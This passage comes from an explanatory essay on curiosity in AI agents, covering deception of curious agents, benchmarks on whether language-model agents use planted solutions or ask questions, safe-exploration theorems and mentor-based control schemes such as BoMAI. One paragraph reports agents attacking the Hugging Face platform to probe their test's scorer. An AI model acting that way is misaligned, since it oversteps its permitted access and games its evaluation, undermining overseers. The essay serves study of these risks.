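The program's effect on answers depended on the model. At three levels of corruption, it raised one model's score by 0.5 to 5.9 points and lowered another's by 1.7 to 4.8. The program would offer little protection from a deliberate liar, who could send the same false text twice.

Telling agents to verify conflicting results modestly reduces how often they adopt false ones. In tests by Yang and colleagues, the rate fell from 40 to 30 per cent for code and from 75 to 70 per cent for search, with almost no loss of accuracy when results were correct. The effect on search was probably smaller because each question had one fixed false answer, which further searches were likely to return again.

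### Curiosity as a target

A deceiver can also exploit an agent's curiosity. *Deceptive Games* (Anderson, Stephenson and colleagues, 2018) presents video games whose rewards lead a player away from the best strategy, even though the player can see the whole game and knows the rules. In one game, the player earns 2 points for killing a hostage and 1 point for rescuing one, but rescuing all three gives the player the power to defeat an enemy worth 14 points. A program that plans only a few moves ahead may kill all three hostages for 6 points, then lose because it cannot defeat the enemy.

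Every program that Anderson and colleagues tested was vulnerable to several kinds of deception, though the programs had different weaknesses. They argue that this follows from limited computing power. A program has to rely on assumptions that usually hold, and a designer can build a game in which they fail. A curiosity drive relies on the assumption that learning something new tends to be useful. They write that a curiosity reward "in itself makes the AI susceptible to deception", and suggest that someone could design a game that punishes exploration. They did not build or test such a game.

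An opponent could also distract a curious agent without making it believe anything false. Suppose the opponent sends the robot 200 reports a day about bridges it never uses, each under a new name so that the robot can't apply what it learned about earlier senders. With the odds from the first example, the robot gains 0.36 bits by checking a camera for each report. A robot that will give up three minutes to gain one bit would spend a minute on each check, or 200 minutes a day. The reward measures that solve the noisy-TV problem don't help here, because the robot learns something from every check.

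An agent that checked only what affected its deliveries would ignore a rival's decoy reports about roads it doesn't use. The rival could still distract it with alarming reports about roads it does use. A curiosity drive makes distraction easier because the decoys don't have to be relevant to the agent's task.

Cloudflare's AI Labyrinth uses a similar tactic against web crawlers, which are programs that collect pages automatically, by feeding them decoy pages. A crawler may follow links because of a fixed rule rather than a reward for learning, so this analogy doesn't show how well decoys work against a curiosity drive.

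### Checking as a game

Checking also affects whether the rival benefits from lying. Suppose the rival runs a road-report service, and the robot loses ten minutes whenever it believes a false report that the bridge is closed. Checking a report takes one minute and always shows whether it is true. The rival gains 4 points from a lie the robot believes, loses 12 from a lie the robot exposes, and gains nothing from a true report.

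If the rival never lied, the robot would stop checking, and if the robot never checked, the rival would always lie. The two are in balance only when neither can do better by changing its behaviour. Let *q* be the share of reports that are false and *v* the share the robot checks. At the balance point,

$$10q = 1 \quad\text{and}\quad 4(1-v) = 12v, \qquad \text{so} \qquad q = 0.1 \quad\text{and}\quad v = 0.25.$$

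The rival lies in one report in ten, and the robot checks one in four.

The rate of lying in this game depends on how long a check takes compared with the delay a lie causes, not on the penalty for exposed lies. If the penalty doubles to 24 points, the robot needs to check only one report in seven to deter the rival, so it checks less and the rival still lies one time in ten. The rival benefits from making checks slower. If it blocks the nearest camera so that a check takes three minutes, the share of false reports rises to 30 per cent. If a check took more than ten minutes, the robot would do better never to check.

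The robot can improve on this balance by committing to a fixed rate of checking. Suppose it checks a random 30 per cent of reports, whatever it believes, and the rival knows this. With one-minute checks, a lie earns the rival an average of 0.7 × 4 − 0.3 × 12 = −0.8 points, so the rival stops lying. The robot spends an average of 0.3 minutes per report on checks, whereas at the balance point it loses a full minute per report to checks and lies combined.

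A curiosity drive might provide this commitment, but a reward for information gain would not sustain it. After 1,000 checks without finding a lie, the robot would estimate the chance of a lie at about one in a thousand and expect only 0.01 bits of information from another check. It would stop checking, and the rival would again benefit from lying. A bonus that grows with the time since the last check, like the one in Dyna-Q+, would keep the robot checking for longer, but the rival might learn to predict the checks. A rule to check reports at random avoids both problems and does not require curiosity.

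### An experiment to separate curiosity from checking

None of these experiments compares agents that plan equally well but differ in whether they have a curiosity drive. Wu and colleagues compared chosen movement with random movement, and the experiments on language models compared tools, prompts and rules. A direct test could use four delivery robots with the same model and the same mistaken estimate that 1 per cent of reports are false, when the true figure starts at 20 per cent. The first robot would never check reports. The second would check them only when it expected checking to help with its deliveries. The third would plan as the second does but also earn a reward for information gain. The fourth would check reports at random, at the third's average rate.

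The experimenters would train an opponent against each robot and give each opponent a fixed budget for lying, slowing checks or using decoys. They would score the robots by parcels delivered in a fixed time, including time spent on checks, because counting exposed lies would favour a robot that checked constantly and delivered nothing.

If the third robot delivered more than both the second and the fourth, curiosity would be protecting it in a way that ordinary planning and routine checking could not. If the fourth did just as well, the benefit would come from checking itself, not from choosing checks by how much the robot learns from them. If the third did worse than the second once the opponent could use decoys, curiosity would be a liability. The experimenters should repeat the test with faster and slower checks, and with cameras the opponent can and cannot control, because the best robot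 may depend on the setting.

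## Whether language-model agents are curious

The designers of those four robots would know which ones had a curiosity drive because they would have built it in, but nobody can check the design of a language-model agent in the same way. A language model is a neural network that takes a text, called its context, as input and gives a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). The agent adds each command it runs and the result to the context, then runs the model again to choose its next step.

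Amayuelas and colleagues argue that current language-model agents explore by sampling and do not investigate. Training sets the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, which stay fixed while the agent works. Designers can make the output more varied by making improbable tokens more likely, by drawing many answers and picking one, or by searching a tree of possible continuations. These methods change how the agent samples from the network's probabilities but don't improve the agent's predictions of how its surroundings will respond.

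### Five requirements

Amayuelas and colleagues set four requirements for curiosity about a subject someone else has chosen, and add a fifth for open-ended work. A system can meet them with any combination of parts, including a memory or a second program alongside the language model. The table applies them to the agent that studies a new material. The original example covers the first four requirements, and the last row extends it to the fifth.

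| Requirement | What the agent does | What would not be enough |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the environment | Works out what each of its hypotheses implies for each experiment | Estimating how sure it is of its own wording |
| Update from interaction | Revises the hypotheses after each result | Knowing the answer from training, or finding it in a fixed library |
| Act to learn | Runs the experiment that should best separate the hypotheses | Choosing experiments only by task reward |
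| Retain the improvement | Uses the revised hypotheses after the results have dropped out of its context | Keeping the results only in its context |
| Choose what to investigate | Decides which property of the material is worth explaining | Answering a question that a person has set |

Suppose the agent thinks the material is equally likely to be any of four compounds. Two of the four dissolve in acid, so an acid test has an expected information gain of 1 bit. Only one scratches glass, so a scratch test has an expected gain of 0.81 bits. All four have the same density, so the agent learns nothing by weighing a sample. If the tests take equally long, an agent that acts to learn starts with the acid test. An agent that picks at random starts with it one time in three, and making its choices more varied would not raise that rate.

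Keeping records is not enough to meet these requirements. Reflexion, an agent that writes notes on its failures, and Voyager, which builds a library of working code, both change their behaviour with experience. But neither has a component that scores its predictions, so neither can choose actions in order to improve those predictions. AlphaEvolve evolves computer programs towards a higher score, but people supply the score, so it does not choose what to investigate.

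Levy and colleagues' text-game system, WorldLLM, meets the first four requirements, according to Amayuelas and colleagues. Its written hypotheses change while its language model's weights stay fixed. Fixed weights therefore don't rule out curiosity, provided that the system as a whole improves its predictions and acts in order to improve them.

Retaining the improvement is the most debatable requirement. A person who forgets everything overnight can still spend the day taking a clock apart to find out how it works. Remembering would make this curiosity more useful, but it seems odd to say the person wasn't curious.

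### Learning from the context

The main objection is that a language model can learn from its context without any change to its weights. If the context contains ten results from a new experiment, the model usually predicts the eleventh better than it would have predicted the first. Researchers call this in-context learning.

A fixed procedure can learn, because the same rule can make better predictions as its history grows. Suppose the delivery robot applies its rule for estimating the bridge's success rate to a coin that lands heads nine times in ten. After nine heads and one tail, it puts the chance of heads at 0.83. Its average surprise has fallen from 1 bit to 0.50, close to the 0.47 it would average if it used the coin's true probability.

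Amayuelas and colleagues accept much of this, and grant that a model can use in-context learning to predict its environment and update from interaction. But better predictions do not by themselves make an agent choose actions that would improve its predictions further, and the improvement disappears once the observations drop out of the context. They add that neither limitation can be overcome "by prompting or sampling differently".

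That last claim goes further than the argument supports. A prompt can tell an agent to list its hypotheses about the material, predict each test's result under every hypothesis, run the test that best distinguishes the hypotheses, and save its conclusions in a file. Current models may do this badly, but only an experiment could show that. If the prompt worked, it would be hard to call WorldLLM curious but not this agent.

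Another objection is that reinforcement learning does change a language model's weights. Amayuelas and colleagues reply that these changes usually happen between periods of use, so they can't reflect what the agent has just observed. However, training might also teach a network a general strategy for investigating, which it could apply to new surroundings with its weights fixed.

### Rewarding progress made in context

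Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?*, trained networks to do something like this. They started with a predictor, a small network that had learned from random actions in many versions of an environment. They froze its weights and trained a second network, the policy, to choose actions. The policy earned its reward only from what its observations taught the predictor in context. Their new reward compares how well the predictor does on later observations with and without the observation in question:

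$$r_t = \sum_{t'=t+1}^{T}\big[\log \rho(s_{t'} \mid h_{t'}) - \log \rho(s_{t'} \mid h_{t'\setminus t})\big].$$

Here ρ is the predictor's probability, *s*<sub>t'</sub> is a later observation and *h*<sub>t'</sub> is everything before it. In *h*<sub>t'\t</sub>, a blank replaces observation *t*.

Suppose the policy flips the coin of unknown bias. If one more flip follows, seeing the first result improves the prediction of the second by 0.08 bits on average. If ten more follow, the total improvement is 0.22 bits, and with more flips it approaches 0.28 bits, which is the information the first flip gives about the coin's bias. The policy earns nothing for flipping a coin when the predictor already assigns probability 1 to its being fair. This calculation is also faster than measures of progress that require retraining the predictor after each observation.

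The reward can go wrong when the result of an action depends on the agent's current situation. Suppose the delivery robot knows the town perfectly, and a police officer sends it at random down one of eight streets. Seeing which street it is on improves the predictor's forecast of the next corner by up to 3 bits, although the robot has learned nothing new about the town. More generally, Elmoznino and colleagues prove that for any reward calculated from a finite number of the predictor's probabilities, there is an environment where the average reward differs from the information gain. The proof covers environments that involve chance and in which one situation affects the next.

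The difficulty disappears when an agent runs a series of separate experiments, where the effect of an action does not depend on the current situation. Elmoznino and colleagues tested three such environments. In one, the policy chose where to measure an unknown surface, and some areas gave noisier readings than others. The other two were the code-breaking game Mastermind and a game about how potions change stones, each with a noisy version in which some results were random. With noise, policies rewarded for surprise did worse than random choice in all three environments, while policies trained on the new reward avoided the noise and learned much more. In Mastermind without noise, rewarding surprise worked about as well as the new reward.

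The theorem shows that the reward cannot equal the information gain in every environment. An agent might still explore well with an imperfect reward, and the three experiments did not test this. Amayuelas and colleagues therefore claim more than the theorem shows when they summarize this research as showing that the approach works only when actions do not change the environment.

The trained policies chose actions for what a network with fixed weights would learn from them, so in-context learning can support acting to learn. But each predictor was a small network specialized for one family of environments. Elmoznino and colleagues note that large general-purpose models are often poorly calibrated, meaning their probabilities don't match how often things happen. A predictor that learned from random actions may also do worse on the unusual data a curious policy collects. The results therefore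 don't show whether an ordinary language-model agent, without such training, investigates anything.

### Finding the answer and ignoring it

An agent that doesn't seek information might at least use what it happens to find. *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* tested this by putting complete solutions where agents were likely to see them. In Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, and SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software problems, a file called solution.sh appeared in the agent's working folder. In AppWorld, where agents handle things like email and calendars through simulated apps, the help text listed a command that "returns the complete solution to this task".

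Agents attempted each task ten times. An agent counted as finding the solution if the solution appeared in the output of one of its commands, and as following it up if the agent ran any command that referred to it, even just to read it. In the table, the first number in each pair is the percentage of runs in which the agent found the solution, and the second is the percentage in which the agent followed it up.

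| Model | Terminal-Bench | SWE-Bench Verified | AppWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 81 / 37 | 98 / 17 | 98 / 0.5 |
| GLM-4.7 | 79 / 50 | 53 / 6 | 100 / 0.3 |
| Command A Reasoning, trained further on terminal tasks | 80 / 50 | 94 / 15 | 91 / 6 |

On SWE-Bench and AppWorld, all three models ignored the great majority of the solutions they found. On Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b followed up about 46 per cent of the solutions it found and GLM-4.7 about 63 per cent, so the paper's claim that agents ignore most discovered solutions does not hold for every model and task. Having solutions available raised gpt-oss-120b's success rate only from 44.5 to 55.9 per cent on Terminal-Bench and from 40.5 to 43.1 per cent on AppWorld.

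Engländer and colleagues had a language model classify the reasoning that followed each ignored find, and it identified no case in which an agent suspected a trap. Agents said they preferred their own approach in at most 5 per cent of these runs. On SWE-Bench, more than 96 per cent of the runs contained no mention of the solution at all. The model gpt-oss-120b followed up the file no more often when it had the ordinary name README.md, which counts against the possibility that agents had learned in training to leave ready-made answers alone without saying so.

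When gpt-oss-120b found the solution file on Terminal-Bench and the experimenters then asked whether anything it had observed could be relevant, its follow-up rate rose from 37 to 53 per cent. The rate was 95 per cent when they told it to look for the file and run it, so the model could use the solution but often failed to consider it.

More reasoning also raised the follow-up rate, from 11 per cent at the lowest setting to 37 per cent at the highest. A prompt telling the agent to investigate every file raised the rate from 23 to 37 per cent, and success on the unmodified tasks from 40 to 44.5 per cent. Engländer and colleagues conclude that the settings that increase curiosity also give the best results. This is true of their prompts but not of their tools. In one setup on SWE-Bench, giving gpt-oss-120b a file editor lowered its follow-up rate from 17 to 11 per cent but raised its success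 rate from 47 to 51 per cent.

A model trained only on AppWorld tasks solved 44 per cent of them on a single attempt, compared with 35 per cent for a model trained on a broader set. But the AppWorld-only model followed up fewer solutions and, over ten attempts, solved slightly fewer tasks. Engländer and colleagues also tried three ways of training agents to notice unexpected information, such as removing and restoring files partway through a task, but none raised the follow-up rate.

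These experiments measured whether agents followed up a useful find. Amayuelas and colleagues cite them as evidence that tool-using agents do not measurably improve their predictions from what they observe, but the experiments did not test that. Even a planner with no curiosity drive should have opened the file, because it would obviously have helped with the task. The results therefore count against the view that ordinary goals are enough to make an agent seek knowledge, at least for these models. All three models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

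### Asking, searching or guessing

The agents in those experiments had access to the answer. When something is missing from the input, an agent has to notice the gap before it can fill it. *QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) tested whether models could identify what was missing from problems that each lacked exactly one fact. In a simple example, Janet had some eggs and ate one, and the goal is to find how many she has now. The model has to pick, from a list of questions, the one about how many eggs she had at the start.

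The leading models of the time scored over 80 per cent on school mathematics but only 40 to 50 per cent on logic and planning. Models that could solve a problem when given all the facts could not always tell which fact was missing when one was left out. On the planning problems, models seldom chose "not sure" even when it was an option. The scores are out of date, but the distinction between solving a problem and knowing what information is missing still matters for agents.

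In later tests, agents had to decide whether to ask. *LHAW* (2026) is a benchmark that removes information from long tasks and gives agents a tool for questioning the user. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) reports how three models behaved in 100 sessions each on such tasks. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52 per cent of its sessions, and its first question came, on average, 43 per cent of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23 per cent of its sessions, on average first doing so 50 per cent of the way through. Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Some of LHAW's gaps are harmless, so not asking isn't always a mistake, but a question halfway through a task may come too late to save the work already done.

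What an agent does also depends on what is missing. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote seven versions of each of 48 tasks for *AM-Bench*. One version was complete. In each of the other six, the goal, the background (such as which file to use) or the rules were either vague or absent. They ran five models with four harnesses, the software that manages a model's context and tools, for 20,160 runs in total. The table gives the average change from the complete version.

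| What is vague or absent | Main effect |
|---|---|
| The goal | Agents completed 57.2 percentage points fewer tasks |
| The background | Agents used 66,600 more tokens per run and succeeded no more often |
| The rules | Agents completed only 2.1 points fewer tasks, but obeyed the intended rules 73.0 points less often |

Some of the agents without a clear goal stopped to ask a question, which the experimenters did not answer. Agents without clear background information may have spent the extra tokens finding and comparing possible sources. When the rules were unclear, agents mostly carried on and broke them.

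To estimate what answers would have achieved, Huang and colleagues replaced each run that contained a question with the same system's average result on the complete task. By this estimate, answers would have recovered some of the unfinished work but prevented few of the rule violations, probably because a missing rule doesn't interrupt the work. In one scheduling task, the rule was a ban on using secret material, and an agent could finish the schedule without seeing any sign of the ban. To discover such a rule, it would have to ask what it is allowed to do even when nothing seems wrong. Estimated gains and the rate of asking also varied more between harnesses than between models, so an agent's tendency to ask depends heavily on the software around the model.

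Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Curiosity Driven Knowledge Retrieval for Mobile Agents*, built an agent that operates phone apps and looks up information when its predictions fail. Before an action, its model predicts a description of the next screen, and afterwards it describes the screen that appeared. The system measures how much the word probabilities in the two descriptions differ, and adds an extra amount when much of the probability lies outside the most likely words. It keeps a running total for each app, and when the total passes a threshold, it searches documentation, source code and records of earlier attempts, and condenses what it finds into a card about the app.

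On AndroidWorld, a benchmark of 116 phone tasks, the cards raised success rates by an average of six percentage points across models. With GPT-5, the agent succeeded on 88.8 per cent of tasks. These figures measure the benefit of the cards, and fetching one for every app might have helped just as much as fetching them only when the agent was uncertain. The uncertainty score has the same weakness as a reward for prediction error, since an app that displays random advertisements would raise it however well the agent understood the buttons. The harm is smaller here, because the agent only looks up a card it doesn't need and then continues with its task.

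*What Do LLM Agents Know About Their World?* (2026) found that insufficient exploration limited agents' knowledge of their surroundings more than failures to retrieve stored information did. It attributes this to training that encourages agents to finish tasks in as few steps as possible. *Exploratory Memory-Augmented LLM Agent via Hybrid On- and Off-Policy Optimization* (2026) tested an agent in ScienceWorld, a simulated environment where an agent may have to search for a red light bulb that isn't in view. Even with reinforcement learning, the agent struggled because it explored too little.

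Giving agents time to explore doesn't always help. In *Look Before You Leap* (2026), agents had up to 100 steps to gather useful information before they received a task, and only some of them did better afterwards. An agent that doesn't yet know its task can easily spend its steps on things that turn out not to matter.

### What the training rewards

If training discourages exploration, a different reward might encourage it. Several methods are meant to make language models curious, but they reward different things. Curiosity-Driven Exploration (CDE), which Dai and colleagues introduced in 2025, gives a bonus for answers that the model itself finds improbable. It measures this by perplexity, which rises from 2 to 4 when the probability the model gave each token in the answer falls from one half to one quarter. According to *Curiosity Driven Knowledge Retrieval for Mobile Agents*, CDE also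 uses disagreement among several networks that estimate future reward.

A perplexity bonus can stop training from settling too early on one kind of answer. But Amayuelas and colleagues object that the bonus measures variety in the model's output, not learning about how the environment responds. An agent could earn the bonus by describing the acid test in unusual words, without putting the sample in acid.

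*Training a Generally Curious Agent* (2025) instead rewards success across many tasks that require a model to gather information. In a guessing game, for example, a model can win more often by asking questions that rule out more possibilities. This reward is extrinsic, so it can produce curious behaviour without a curiosity drive. The behaviour is useful outside training only if it carries over to new kinds of work. Engländer and colleagues trained models on ordinary tasks and found that the tendency to follow up useful finds carried over only partly. On SWE-Bench, a model trained on software problems followed up a solution in 21 per cent of runs, compared with 15 per cent for one trained on terminal tasks.

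Another approach rewards individual questions. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that prompts alone led models either to ask about every request or to ask vague questions. They therefore reward each question by how much the user's reply raises the probability that a separate, frozen model assigns to the correct answer. A rise from 0.25 to 0.5 is a gain of 1 bit. A second reward teaches the model being trained when to ask and when to answer.

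When the reward is tied to the correct answer, an agent earns nothing for learning useless facts, but the trainer has to know the answer to every training problem. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) also uses an information-gain reward to train agents to recover details a user has left out. *Asking What Matters* (2026) adds that, in software tasks, a good question has to concern something important and be one the user can answer.

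SENSEI and AutoDiscovery come closest to rewarding an agent for learning about its environment. SENSEI trains a model of the environment on its own interactions, so what it learns remains in the model's weights, and it explores where that model is most uncertain. Amayuelas and colleagues point out that SENSEI's designers fix what counts as interesting before exploration begins.

AutoDiscovery uses a reward to direct a search through scientific hypotheses, without training the language model. It measures how strongly the model believes a hypothesis before and after testing it on real data, and rewards a large change. If a result moves the belief from 50 to 90 per cent, the information gain is 0.53 bits. A false result caused by a bug in the analysis would earn the same reward as a correct one if it moved the belief as far. AutoDiscovery can choose which questions to pursue, but only within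 datasets that people supply.

### Four behavioural tests

If a system has separate parts, researchers can check whether it meets the requirements by inspecting its design. For agents whose calculations are hidden inside a large network, Amayuelas and colleagues propose four behavioural tests, one for each requirement except choosing what to investigate.

Experimenters would test whether an agent predicts its environment by asking it to predict the result of each action before taking it. Before adding the acid, the agent with the new material would have to say whether the sample will dissolve. A model could do well on this test because its training data included similar materials, so a good score wouldn't show that it had learned anything during the study.

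To test whether an agent updates from interaction, experimenters would give one copy of it a fixed set of results, withhold them from another copy, and compare their predictions for experiments that neither has seen. If the first copy's errors fall more, the results must have helped. In-context learning could be enough to pass the test.

The test described earlier for whether an agent acts to learn is to switch off its intrinsic signal and see whether it stops preferring informative actions. An ordinary language model has no separate signal to switch off, but experimenters could instead tell it the result of the acid test in advance. If it still prefers the acid test to weighing the sample, it probably wasn't choosing the acid test for its information. If the preference disappears, information is a more plausible explanation.

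To find a curiosity drive, the experimenters would also have to make sure the agent expected no later use for the result. An agent that has to name the compound the next day has a reason other than curiosity to run the acid test now.

To test retention, experimenters clear the agent's context. Its predictions should stay accurate if it keeps its memory and get worse if they erase the memory too. An agent could pass by saving its conclusions in a notes file. One that already knew the answers from training would fail, because its predictions would stay accurate even without the notes.

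An agent that passed all four tests would meet the requirements in its behavior, but the tests would not show where it stores its predictions or how it chooses what to learn. A failure would also be hard to interpret, because an agent might fail with one prompt and pass with another. A single reminder made gpt-oss-120b follow up many more solutions. Experimenters would therefore have to repeat the tests with several prompts and harnesses. Existing benchmarks can't replace these tests, because they mostly score the finished work, and an agent that learned during the task can get the same score as one that already knew the answer.

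## Whether curiosity makes an agent safer or more dangerous

If tests like these revealed a curiosity drive in an agent, its owners would still have to decide whether they wanted the agent to have one. An agent that learns by acting can do damage while it learns, and some damage is permanent. A much more capable agent might also become curious about people, which could give it a reason to look after them or to experiment on them.

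### The price of trying everything

Much of the theory of reinforcement learning assumes that an agent can get from any situation to any other. No mistake is permanent in such an environment, which researchers call ergodic. The assumption holds for a video game that restarts after each death, but not for a robot that can fall into a river.

In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) prove that in a difficult enough world, an asymptotically optimal agent is certain either to destroy itself eventually or to lose every opportunity to do so. An agent is asymptotically optimal if it eventually does as well as possible, from whatever position it has reached, in every environment that a computer program could generate. This is a weak requirement, since even an agent caught in a trap meets it.

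A world is difficult enough if it satisfies the No Heaven Assumption. Rewards range from 0 to 1, and the assumption is that no course of action keeps the agent's reward close to 1 for nearly the whole period it plans for. The agent can still receive a reward of 1 from time to time, even infinitely often.

Suppose a delivery robot must be optimal in every computable world. It has crossed a bridge nine times during floods and decides never to do so again. There is a computable world that has been identical to the real one so far, but in which a tenth crossing would bring the maximum reward forever. As long as the robot stays off the flooded bridge, it sees the same things in both worlds and behaves the same way, so in that other world it would go on earning less than the maximum. To be optimal there too, it has to make the tenth crossing, and then by the same reasoning the eleventh.

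Cohen and colleagues call this the Try Everything Lemma. It covers any plan a program could carry out for a finite number of steps, starting from any recurring situation the agent can recognize.

The second step is short. If each crossing has at least a chance ε of sweeping the robot away, its chance of surviving *n* crossings is at most

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n.$$

With ε at 1 per cent, the robot has a 37 per cent chance of surviving 100 crossings and a 0.004 per cent chance of surviving 1,000. It never stops crossing, so its chance of surviving forever is zero unless dangerous opportunities stop arising. Cohen and colleagues call an agent incapacitated if it can no longer find any way to destroy itself, because an advanced agent in that position has usually lost a great deal of freedom. They compare it to a patient in a mental hospital who isn't allowed a pen. But the definition also covers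 a robot in a town whose council has made every road safe, and that robot seems to have lost very little.

The proof also applies to events other than the agent's own destruction. If the robot keeps getting opportunities to run over a pedestrian, the theorem implies that it will eventually do so. Cohen and colleagues prove a slightly weaker version for agents that become optimal only on average, which covers opportunities that make up a lasting share of the agent's time.

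The problem is thorough exploration, whatever motivates it, even though the paper's title mentions curiosity. The theorem applies to BayesExp and a related agent called Inq, which both seek information, but also to Thompson sampling, which has no reward for learning.

An engineer can avoid the result by giving up the guarantee. AIXI, for example, stops exploring when another trial no longer seems worthwhile. It may miss a better reward forever, but it also stops taking the risks of exploring. This seems reasonable to Cohen and colleagues, given their theorem. One of the three made a similar choice as a child, when he wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, although it bothered him that he might be missing something wonderful.

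The theorem rules out a general method of exploration that is both completely thorough and safe in a dangerous world. It also doesn't specify when the disaster would occur, so a robot that works for five years might never encounter it. And a delivery robot doesn't need to perform optimally in every computable universe.

### What a curiosity drive adds to the risk

Suppose the robot thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a cracked bridge will collapse under it. It would gain 0.47 bits of information on average by crossing. If its designer has set a penalty of 1,000 points for losing the robot, crossing has an expected penalty of 100 points. The robot would cross out of curiosity only if β, the weight on its reward for learning, were above about 213 points per bit.

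Curiosity is more dangerous when the extrinsic reward leaves something out. Suppose a collapse would crush a boat below but leave the robot unharmed, and the designer didn't think to penalize harm to boats. If the robot has nothing better to do, any β above zero is enough to send it across. A pure knowledge-seeking agent avoids traps it expects because it couldn't learn anything there. This protects the agent's own ability to learn, but it would protect the boat only if the agent still had something to learn from it.

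Removing the curiosity drive would not prevent all harmful information-seeking. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a report for the AI evaluation organization METR, found that the OpenAI agents that attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026 seemed mainly to want to understand how the scorer of their test worked. This isn't evidence of a curiosity drive, because an agent that wants only a passing score has the same reason to study the scorer.

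### Limits on what an agent may try

Designers can restrict what an agent may do to learn. Some of the methods Cohen and colleagues list allow only actions after which the agent can probably return to where it was, or actions that lead to situations like those it has already seen. Others change how the agent compares plans, for example by choosing the plan with the best worst case or by subtracting points for risk. An agent can also practise in a simulation.

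All of these safeguards give up some knowledge or some usefulness. A robot that took only reversible actions could never hand over a parcel, because it couldn't count on getting it back. One that judged each road by its worst plausible outcome would avoid unfamiliar roads and so never learn more about them. A robot trained in simulation wouldn't learn that bridges can rot unless a programmer had included rot in the simulation.

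Inadequate inputs create a deeper problem, because the agent uses its own model to decide which actions are safe. A robot that wrongly believes a rotten bridge is sound will class crossing it as reversible and go ahead. Restricting an agent to actions it considers reversible therefore works best against dangers it already suspects.

### Letting a mentor explore

Another remedy is for someone who knows the dangers to do the exploring. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, describe an agent called BoMAI that works in episodes of fixed length. In most episodes, BoMAI chooses the actions that should earn the most reward according to its most probable model of the world. In exploratory episodes, a human mentor chooses every action and BoMAI learns from the results. The probability that an episode is exploratory is

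$$p = \min\{1,\ \eta \times \text{IG}\},$$

where IG is how much BoMAI expects to learn from the episode, about both the world and the mentor's habits, and η is a number the designer sets. If η is 0.1, BoMAI always calls the mentor when it expects to gain 10 bits or more, and one time in ten when it expects to gain 1 bit. So its expected learning determines when exploration happens but not which actions are tried.

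BoMAI calls the mentor less and less because it starts with a finite amount to learn. Suppose it begins with 1,000 bits of uncertainty. It has at least a one in ten chance of calling the mentor only when it expects to learn at least 1 bit from the call, so each such episode yields at least 0.1 bits on average. By its own estimate, BoMAI can therefore expect at most 10,000 such episodes. The real number could be much higher if it initially considered the truth very unlikely.

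Cohen and colleagues prove that BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward as its mentor. They expect it to earn far more because, unlike any person, it would learn everything that can be learned from its observations. Once its owners were satisfied, they could dismiss the mentor, though they would lose any guarantee of further improvement.

The mentor is separate from BoMAI's other safeguard, which is meant to stop it from seeking power. BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator, and the episode ends when the operator leaves. By the time it could affect the outside world, it has already received all the reward it is designed to maximize.

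Cohen and colleagues adapted the idea in 2020 for an agent called Mentee, which doesn't need episodes. It estimates how much it would learn by handing control to the mentor for various lengths of time, and it has the same two guarantees. They tested it in a maze of ten by ten tiles, where each tile had a 20 per cent chance of holding a trap that took away 30 points at every step from then on. An agent that steps onto five unfamiliar tiles has about a one in three chance of avoiding every trap. The mentor avoided all the traps but otherwise moved at random.

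Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee earned more reward than its mentor, and more than Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee gave the mentor control in about 7 per cent of steps. The comparison was uneven because only Mentee had help from a mentor who knew where the traps were. The experiment shows that an agent can make good use of a cautious but aimless mentor, but it does not establish a general way to explore safely.

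The mentor has to be trustworthy about the relevant dangers, so a flying robot needs a pilot and a surgical robot needs a surgeon. The guarantee is also relative to what the mentor does. If the mentor always takes the ring road, the robot may never learn that the bridge is better. Even with a perfect mentor, only the exploration is safe. Mentee could still destroy itself while acting on its own if it wrongly assumed that a new situation resembled a familiar one. No computer could run the ideal versions of BoMAI or Mentee, because each has to consider an enormous range of possible worlds that includes the true one.

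A simpler arrangement is for the mentor to watch the agent and veto dangerous actions. Cohen and colleagues think this is better than Mentee if the mentor can recognize the danger in time. But people often stay safe by habit, without knowing which dangers they are avoiding. A driver who has never taken a loaded van onto an old bridge after heavy rain may not know that it would be dangerous.

In 2020, every formal guarantee Cohen and colleagues knew of that was stronger than matching a mentor's performance also doomed the agent. They compare having a mentor to childhood. Parents spend years keeping their children's surroundings safe enough that a child might break an arm but not a neck, while the child learns which unknown things are too dangerous to investigate.

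### Musk's case for a curious AI

The harm in all these examples is accidental. Elon Musk's argument is about a curious AI's goals, and he thinks curiosity itself could be the safeguard. When he introduced his company xAI in 2023, he said that the safest AI would be "maximally curious and truth-seeking", as Fortune (2023) reported. He argued that an AI trying to understand the universe would favour humanity because humanity is much more interesting than its absence. According to CMSWire, he thought that all the planets, moons and asteroids in the solar system together were probably less interesting than people. He preferred this plan to programming morality into an AI, because someone would have to decide whose morality to use, and because he feared that an AI trained towards certain values might flip to their opposite.

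Musk set out the argument more fully in February 2026, in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said that understanding the universe takes intelligence and, he thinks, consciousness, so an AI trying to understand it would want to increase both. It would want more kinds of mind ("scope") as well as more minds ("scale"). He argued that eliminating humanity would increase scale only slightly, by freeing resources for a few more identical robots, and the AI would lose the chance to see how humanity develops. He said that Mars is boring compared with Earth because it is mostly rocks, and that people could have exterminated chimpanzees but set up protected areas for them instead.

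Musk presented this as a matter of probability and said that trying was better than not trying. He doesn't expect people to stay in control of something vastly more intelligent than they are. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, Zvi Mowshowitz gives Musk credit for admitting this but objects that Musk still plans to build such a system. Mowshowitz also quotes Rob Bensinger, who denies that humanity's only chance is for an AI to find people worth keeping.

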